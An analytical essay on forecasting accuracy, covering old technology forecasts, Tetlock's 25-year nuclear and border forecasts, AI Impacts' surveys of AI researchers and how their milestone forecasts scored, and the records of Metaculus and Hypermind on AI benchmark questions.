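His first complaint is vagueness. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether this would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that could beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. When Mullins looked up a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over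 in 2000, her two sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple trend line, to show which forecasts were easy. The studies above have neither probabilities nor a baseline.

Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that organizers had apparently never gone back to check the results of even the best-known forecasting exercises. Some specialists don't treat accuracy as the main goal. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as desirable but "not necessarily required for a successful forecast". Selection is another problem, because researchers can only check forecasts that someone published and kept, and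 striking predictions are more likely to survive than dull ones.

These objections cast more doubt on the overall hit rates than on comparisons within a study, where the same judges applied the same rule to every field. Three studies with different rules found that forecasts about computing did better than others, and vagueness alone is unlikely to explain that. But without a baseline, the studies can't show whether the forecasters had more skill in computing or an easier task, since anyone may have been able to forecast it by extending past trends.

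Reviews of individual futurists disagree for similar reasons. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb to score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he judged Asimov's record good, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's in between, and saw no reason in the results to dismiss long-range forecasting. The programmer Dan Luu disputed that reading in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), which scored a different group of well-known futurists and found that most had very poor records. Neither group was a random sample of people who made predictions, so the choice of futurists could explain much of the disagreement.

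### Old predictions of human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI predictions is in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed considerably with one another, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

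Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used described how people reached their predictions, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries, so a specialist who argued from a model would have been counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their data can't show whether experts predict AI better than other people, but the finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

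The collection also probably overrepresents people who expected AI soon, since someone who thinks it is centuries away has less reason to publish a date. Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 reduce this problem because everyone invited is asked the same question. For most of the 95 predictions, anyone checking in 2012 could tell only whether the date had passed without human-level AI, which is enough to identify forecasts that were too early but not those that were good.

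### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which preceded the Good Judgment Project, avoids several of Muehlhauser's objections because its forecasters gave probabilities on precisely worded questions. Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead.

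The scores show a gentler decline in accuracy, though from a low starting point. Open Philanthropy compares forecasts one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. For forecasters working in their own field, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points at the short horizon and 16 at the long one. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the short horizon and 13% at the long one. People forecasting outside their field did almost as well.

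Unpublished data from the Good Judgment Project suggest that skill affects how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely side, while superforecasters were substantially better than chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Even the longer of these horizons is far short of a decade.

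Tetlock also collected forecasts over much longer periods, and the last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. People counted as experts if they said that the topic was central to their career or that they had written about it.

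The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The "actual frequency" forecaster assigns every country the true rate of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
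| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, experts beat non-experts and both baselines at 10 and 25 years, mainly because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, although both groups still beat the baselines.

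The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period, and the study counted Pakistan and North Korea twice because it asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. The statistical test treats each country and horizon as a separate observation, so it probably makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and the rushed answers, given at about one country a minute. The scale used steps of 10 percentage points, so people had to round a 3% risk down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

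They also tested how far the results depended on the course of history. The experts' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb after 2008, and shrunk if there had been a nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because no such war happened. If one had broken out by 2007, their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For a rare catastrophe, even 25 years of outcomes may be little help in working out who judged the risk correctly. The two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing who had done better so far would not have helped anyone choose between them.

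### Comparing horizons on the same questions

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compared a platform's short-range forecasts with its long-range ones, but found too many confounding factors to conclude confidently how accuracy changes with distance. People forecast different things at different distances, and they may pick long-range questions whose answers look obvious. More encouragingly, Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that longer horizons did not hurt the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's own staff when they estimated the probability that their grants would achieve particular results. But the same problem applies, because the staff write their own questions.

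A Metaculus tournament on 30 data series from the website Our World in Data avoids this by having the same people forecast each series for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, or 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years from 2022. The tournament was open to everyone on the platform, and a smaller group of "Pro" forecasters, chosen from the most accurate 2%, answered separately. The first two dates have now passed. The table compares both groups' median forecasts for 2025 with the latest figures for some of the series.

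| Series | Pro median | Public median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| World population | 8.18 billion | 8.21 billion | About 8.2 billion |
| CO₂ emissions, billion tonnes | 38.1 | 36.2 | About 38.1 |
| People living in liberal democracies | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion | About 0.6 billion |
| Fastest supercomputer, exaFLOP per second | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
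| Largest AI training run, FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Forecasters did well on series that changed steadily and badly on several that did not. Supercomputers improved much more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI companies used far more computing power for training than forecast. Because these errors were in opposite directions, a general rule that forecasters underestimate computing would not have helped.

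Forecasts of the compute used in the largest AI training run were further off for 2025 than for 2023. The largest run in 2023 was probably the one for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Pro median for that year was roughly 8 times too low, and the public median was roughly 4 times too low. For 2025, the Pro median was about 17 times too low and the public median about 8 times too low. The Pros had been closer than the public on space launches and emissions, but they were further off on AI training in both years. This is a single series, and medians alone can't show whether the outcomes fell within the ranges that forecasters thought plausible.

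Some of the tournament's questions may never get a clear answer. The US institute that tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome appears to have stopped updating its figures in 2022. Muehlhauser found the same kind of problem in forecasts from the 1960s. For the data series that are still being updated, the first ten-year results are due after 2032.

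## Surveys of AI researchers and what became of their dates

AI Impacts, the project that found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, has collected predictions from AI researchers since 2016. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times with almost identical questions. In the first two rounds it wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and offered respondents $50.

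The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that no major disruption holds science back. Each answer consists of three years, each paired with a probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Newspapers quote the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

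AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that round come from a press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last column gives the combined date for a related question about when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations |
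|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 response rate is based on the 1,634 invitations reported by the blog Slate Star Codex. In 2024, 2,052 of 19,874 people replied, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the 2022 date as 2059, and later corrections to the data and code moved it by a year.

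### Why a moving date doesn't show accuracy

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 18 years between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, the period in which ChatGPT came out. The new venues probably don't explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

The table shows that researchers changed their minds, but we can't yet tell whether the old or the new view is more accurate, because nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. If it arrives in 2060, the 2022 answers will have been closer than the 2024 ones.

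The combined date has moved earlier in every repeat of the survey, which is weak evidence that researchers adjust their forecasts too slowly. A calibrated forecaster's probability of HLMI by 2050, for example, should not drift predictably upwards, because someone who expects to raise it next year has a reason to raise it now. But the first move was tiny, and the other two may both be reactions to the same surprise, the success of large language models.

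Different people also answer each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

The earliest HLMI date to pass will be of little help in judging the researchers' accuracy. In 2023, their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will be consistent with their forecast, but even more consistent with the forecast of someone who expected HLMI in 2100.

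### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be scored. The 2016 survey included 32 such tasks, among them folding laundry, writing a pop song and winning at poker. A task counted as feasible if a lab with ample resources could get an AI system to do it with less than a year's work, whether or not any lab wanted to try.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked which milestones on the list had been publicly demonstrated by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. If a lab had reached a milestone by then, it could presumably have done so with a year's work starting in early 2022, so he compared the outcomes with the chances researchers had given for five and a half years after the survey. For each task, he used the median years in which respondents expected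 the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Chance that researchers gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Researchers' answers implied that about nine milestones would be reached, and Levermore counted ten. They were roughly right about the overall pace, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and generating video from a photograph all had 50% dates in 2026, but AI could do them more than three years earlier. Researchers had also given at least an even chance that AI would by then fold laundry as well as a person and beat the best players at the video game StarCraft, but Levermore judged that it could do neither.

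The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore tested whether moving all the dates earlier or later would have improved it. Multiplying every expected waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Smaller shifts in either direction also made it worse.

Levermore also shuffled the dates among the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But a forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance, matching the overall success rate of nine out of 32, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers.

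Allan Murphy's decomposition shows that the researchers gained so little because their calibration error (0.018) nearly cancelled out their discrimination (0.021). More than two-thirds of the discrimination came from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker, the only one with a 90% chance. Rounding doesn't explain the result. Levermore rounded most of the chances down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which he considered unfair to the researchers, but estimating each chance by drawing straight lines between the stated dates gives a score of 0.22.

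Part of the problem may be that respondents favoured round numbers. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median answers were exactly five years for a 10% chance and ten years for a 50% chance. These 13 included transcribing speech, assembling Lego and building a two-legged robot that could beat people in a five-kilometre race. Four of them had been reached by February 2023, but no one could have picked out those four from the medians, which were the same for all 13.

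The blogger Scott Alexander was more impressed, and in *Through a Glass Darkly* he credited the survey's 352 experts with predicting an AI revolution that nobody else saw coming. This is fair about the overall pace, but the researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would master first.

### How much depends on the verdicts

Many of the milestones can be read in more than one way, and Levermore's own 90% range for the number reached was 7 to 15. The first version of his post gave a score of 0.19, but he changed two verdicts after readers objected. He had counted the StarCraft milestone as reached because an AI system had beaten professionals more than half the time. A reader pointed out that the system could not beat the top champions, and Levermore decided that "the best" players had to mean the very best. He had also doubted that AI could explain its moves in a game, until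 he played Scrabble with ChatGPT and it explained its moves well.

The total stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21. The whole increase came from the game explanations, which researchers had given only a 10% chance. Changing the StarCraft verdict didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whatever happens.

Three other disputes show how the wording matters:

- **Essays.** One milestone was a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore judged that AI had not reached it, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays below-average marks. He later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but said it had come out too late to count. However, the survey asked what the best labs could do, whether or not they had released it, and OpenAI had almost certainly built the underlying model by then.
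- **Translation.** The standard was a fluent amateur. One reader thought ChatGPT met it after a few quick tests. Levermore asked three friends who spoke two languages, and all of them thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He left the milestone as not reached.
- **Sorting and Python.** One task was to sort very large lists, and another was to write simple Python code for sorting, given only a description and some examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts at first thought neither had been met, because the questions required a particular kind of neural network to do the task in a particular way. Language models had also seen many sorting programs in training, so it was unclear whether they had been "given only" the examples. Levermore took the phrase to cover what a system receives when it does the task, and counted both.

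The table shows how the score changes with these verdicts, using Levermore's method.

| Verdicts | Milestones reached | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 10 | 0.21 |
| Python code doesn't count | 9 | 0.19 |
| Sorting large lists doesn't count | 9 | 0.21 |
| Essays count | 11 | 0.24 |
| Essays and translation count | 12 | 0.26 |

If both essays and translation count, the researchers did slightly worse than someone who said 50% to everything. They also seem to have underestimated progress overall, expecting nine milestones when 12 were reached. One person's reading of two sentences can therefore change both the researchers' score and whether they seem to have predicted too much progress or too little.

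### Later dates for tasks AI could already do

Levermore expected to have about twice as much data within another five years. A new scoring could already cover most of the list, because 28 of the 32 milestones had 50% dates in 2026 or earlier. It could also include the other half of the 2016 respondents, who gave the chance that AI could do each task within 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore left them out because none of those dates had arrived.

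The repeat surveys suggest that luck played a part in the 2016 result. AI Impacts kept the old tasks on the list even if AI could arguably do them already. In 2022, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing simple Python code by around 2027, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2025. Levermore judged that AI had reached the milestone by February 2023. The 2022 respondents also put the 50% date several years away for other tasks that ChatGPT could do within months of the survey. Levermore agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad and that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent progress across the field. But some forecasts had improved, such as the date for answering open-ended factual questions, which had moved from ten years away to about three.

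Grace and colleagues compared expected dates for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later. Over the same period, the expected date for HLMI moved earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the later dates for most of the tasks.

AI researchers may have answered poorly partly because they specialise. In 2023, each respondent received four of 39 tasks, so someone who worked on computer vision might have had to say when a robot would fold laundry or when a machine would write a hit song.

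### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group gives the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other gives the chance that it will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If people had firm beliefs about the timing, both methods would produce about the same curve.

AI researchers often give later dates when asked how likely a milestone is within a given number of years than when asked how long it will take to reach a given probability. In 2023, respondents asked for a date put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In 2016, the median answer from those asked for a date was 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but the other group's median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. For a top-40 pop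 song, the first group gave ten years for a 50% chance, and the second gave a 27.5% chance within ten years. But Levermore looked at ten of the 2016 tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The combined date of 2047 therefore lies between two very different answers. Levermore's score also depends on the method, because it covers only the people who named a year, and asking for a year tended to produce forecasts of faster progress.

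The two groups can't both be calibrated. Suppose they had given the same answers about 100 different technologies, with one group giving each a 50% chance of existing within 40 years and the other 30%. At most one group's figure could match the share that existed after 40 years. The researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference can't come from one group knowing more about AI.

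### Every task or every occupation

The difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even larger. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI). Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey calls full automation of labor. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI should also have full automation, or be very close to it. The chance of full automation by any given year should then be at least about as high as the chance of HLMI.

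The answers imply the opposite. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098. A newspaper could accurately report either of the 2024 dates as the year researchers expect machines to overtake people, depending on which question it used.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but the questions differ in ways that may matter. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task". In the 2024 preprint,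 Grace and colleagues add that people may think of physical work only when a question mentions occupations, or may estimate when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

If respondents had different events in mind, both dates could be reasonable, but neither could safely be quoted as the date for human-level AI, because readers wouldn't know which event it referred to. If respondents had the same event in mind, at least one set of answers is badly calibrated, whatever happens.

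*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) anticipated that wording would affect the answers and already described a third approach, which was to ask about recent progress and extrapolate from it. In 2023, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the typical area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. However, the extrapolation covers one area of AI at a time and assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't show that the HLMI answer is right.

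AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes a more cautious summary that combines the two questions. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty better than a single year does, but a wide range that combines two inconsistent answers isn't necessarily calibrated.

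### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys don't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the concern that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

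Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answers these criticisms in its *FAQ*. She considers 15% normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

Her other replies concern how people decide whether to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known there would be questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. So not many people can have dropped out halfway through because the questions upset them.

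AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied in 2023. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were about 84% as likely. Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

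Grace considers one check for selection bias especially strong. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a special interest in AI risk, yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

These checks make it unlikely that worried activists produced the risk figures, but they are less informative about the dates. Respondents and non-respondents were matched on gender and education, which can't show whether people who expect rapid progress are more likely to reply than others with the same background. The response rate has also fallen in every round, and at 10% the views of non-respondents matter more. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies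 now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If the people who build the most advanced systems expect faster progress than other researchers, the combined date is later than a representative sample would give.

### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would consist of people who weren't selected or trained as forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". In the *FAQ*, Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses. She adds that researchers disagree so widely that most must be quite far off, though their combined forecast could still be good. She also argues that governments have to guess about AI, and that the open guesses of many informed people are often better than the hidden guesses of a few officials.

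Combining forecasts reduces error when individual forecasts are wrong in different directions. It can't remove an error that most people share, and the wording effects look like shared errors. Surveying more researchers makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show whether 17 years or 34 is the better answer.

The survey also can't show which respondents forecast well. Someone who answered four task questions in 2023 will have at most four scores once the outcomes are known, which is too few to separate skill from luck.

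## Forecasting platforms on AI questions

Metaculus users choose their own questions, revise their forecasts and receive scores, unlike people who take an AI Impacts survey. Anyone can sign up, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, so nobody has selected the users for expertise or past accuracy, though some may have both. They all enjoy forecasting enough to do it unprompted.

Letting forecasters choose their own questions probably makes them more accurate, because someone who knows nothing about computer vision can skip questions about it. But it also means that a different group answers each question, so the platform's record doesn't show how accurate any fixed group of people is.

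### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The main figure on each Metaculus question is the community prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. A few extreme forecasts barely move the median, and the weighting keeps old forecasts that users have stopped updating from holding it back. Unlike users of prediction markets such as Kalshi or Polymarket, Metaculus users don't trade with one another.

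In 2023, the site also had a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better past results and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. Comparing the two forecasts gives a rough test of whether a good track record carries over to AI, since both draw on the same users and questions.

### The record up to 2023

The scores come from the 2023 analysis by Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked for Metaculus. Besides the 64 yes-or-no questions described earlier, it covered 88 questions with numerical answers. They rescaled each numerical question's range to 0 to 1 and used a uniform probability distribution over that range as the baseline. Lower scores are better throughout.

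| | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 numerical questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Both forecasts beat the baselines. On numerical questions, the lead was too large to be luck, but the baseline was a flat curve, which is easy to beat because it treats every value the question writer allowed as equally likely. For the yes-or-no questions, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* points out that someone would get the Brier score of 0.210 by saying 54% for everything that happened and 46% for everything that didn't.

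Favouring users with good records seems to have helped on the yes-or-no questions, where the Metaculus Prediction did better, but not on the numerical ones. Extremizing may explain the difference. On the numerical questions with the worst forecasts, the community was already overconfident, and Metaculus' staff noted that extremizing increased the overconfidence. The comparison can't separate the effect of extremizing from that of favouring users with good records.

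Mühlbacher and Scoblic also plotted the community's calibration. They drew a 50% interval around the share of questions that resolved "yes" at each level of probability, and about half of the intervals included the community's stated probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce the same pattern, but with so few questions, somewhat miscalibrated forecasts could too. If 64 questions were split into ten equal groups, a 50% interval around a share of one half would be about 27 percentage points wide, and a 90% interval about 65 points wide. Mühlbacher and Scoblic therefore claimed only that they lacked the data to call the community badly calibrated.

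Metaculus was responding to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which highlighted the community's Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Metaculus objected that the 0.237 covered only one of its four AI categories. But the earlier analysis also used a harder baseline than 50%. About 37% of its yes-or-no AI questions had resolved "yes", and a forecaster who said 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but the Metaculus Prediction beat it with a score of 0.168.

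A later addition to that analysis breaks down the scores by the time left until a question resolved. The community's Brier score was 0.240 six months ahead, on 21 AI questions, and 0.254 a year ahead, on 13 questions. Forecasting 50% on every question would have done about as well. The Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by their record, scored 0.119 and 0.107 over the same periods. These are the most favourable figures for such weighting, though 13 questions is a very small sample.

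### Whether users expected too much progress

In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) examined whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, which an average score doesn't show. The analysis used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts correct, a count this low would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dillon considered the evidence weak because the questions probably weren't independent.

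On 16 numerical questions, eight outcomes pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two outcomes, both counts of research papers, fell inside the community's 50% ranges, when about eight should have. So the clearest fault in these early forecasts was overconfidence in both directions.

### Benchmarks, computing, papers and money

Open Philanthropy paid for a larger set of questions, which Metaculus ran as a tournament with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. All 69 had numeric answers, and he used the Metaculus Prediction from when each question closed, between four months and two years before the outcome.

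The average log score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, according to Open Philanthropy. On this version of the log score, higher is better and a flat curve would score 0. A Metaculus employee called the comparison unfair because most questions on the site close much nearer to the time they resolve. Without two questions about graphics card performance per dollar, the average would have been 0.93, still well below 2.17.

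Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, and 31 of the 69 outcomes fell inside the 50% ranges, close to the 34 or 35 expected. But the results differed by subject. In the table below, the typical error is the median percentage gap between forecast and outcome.

| Subject | Questions | Faster than forecast | Slower than forecast | Typical error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
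| AI benchmarks | 32 | 20 | 11 | 1% to 2% | 0.79 |
| Computing | 10 | 2 | 8 | 18% | −0.60 |
| Research papers | 17 | 2 | 15 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Economics | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 1.21 |

One benchmark result matched the forecast exactly. For economics and papers, "faster" means a higher figure than forecast.

Forecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores and overestimated nearly everything else. Their errors on benchmarks look small because the scores moved by only a few points, but their ranges were often even narrower. For example, they expected the record on COCO, a test of finding objects in images, to be 57.4 in June 2021, with a 50% range from 57.3 to 57.6, which amounted to forecasting no change. A month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, which reached 58.7, in line with the trend of earlier years. Prieto thought forecasters had made the same mistake on another image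 benchmark by sticking to the current record as months passed without news.

Predicting no change was sometimes right. On four benchmark questions, forecasters had put much of their probability almost exactly on the right answer and scored more than 5 points on each. On the other 28, their average score was 0.04, no better than a flat probability curve would get.

The forecasters expected about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, partly because they assumed that exponential growth would continue, but researchers posted about 8,100. Their worst errors on computing came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics cards, caused by a chip shortage after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. As a result, their forecast of performance per dollar for January 2022 was three times too high.

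The economic forecasts are early evidence on whether people misjudge the economic side of AI differently from its capabilities. Most were close, and the tendency to overestimate was small enough to be chance. The two large misses were on stock market questions. Forecasters expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but it was worth $1.05 trillion. They also overestimated the price of a fund of technology shares by 64%. Technology shares had slumped in 2022, so these misses are weak evidence that forecasters expected too much from AI. None of the resolved economic questions were about AI companies' revenue, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a 2025 survey underestimated it.

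Prieto found the gap between benchmarks and the other subjects statistically significant, with some doubt about economics. But the 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 tests, most of them at two or three dates, so they provide less evidence than 32 separate tests would. Nearly all came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after. Prieto later gave an 80% chance that Metaculus had really underestimated benchmark progress, but expected forecasters to have learned from it.

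He also scored an earlier set of Metaculus questions, answered by a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average log score on 11 numerical questions was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701. That fits the idea that selected people forecast AI better than an open crowd, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

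The largest early error in forecasting AI capability came from another platform, Hypermind. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts there of the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

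| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt admitted he would have done worse. When he first saw the forecasts, he thought the expected progress on MATH was surprisingly fast.

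The MATH result was partly due to timing. The paper on Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the longer-range forecasts. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%.

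The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some ranges could be. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record on Metaculus and other platforms, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026. They did not foresee the jump, despite their record, their interest in AI and decent pay.

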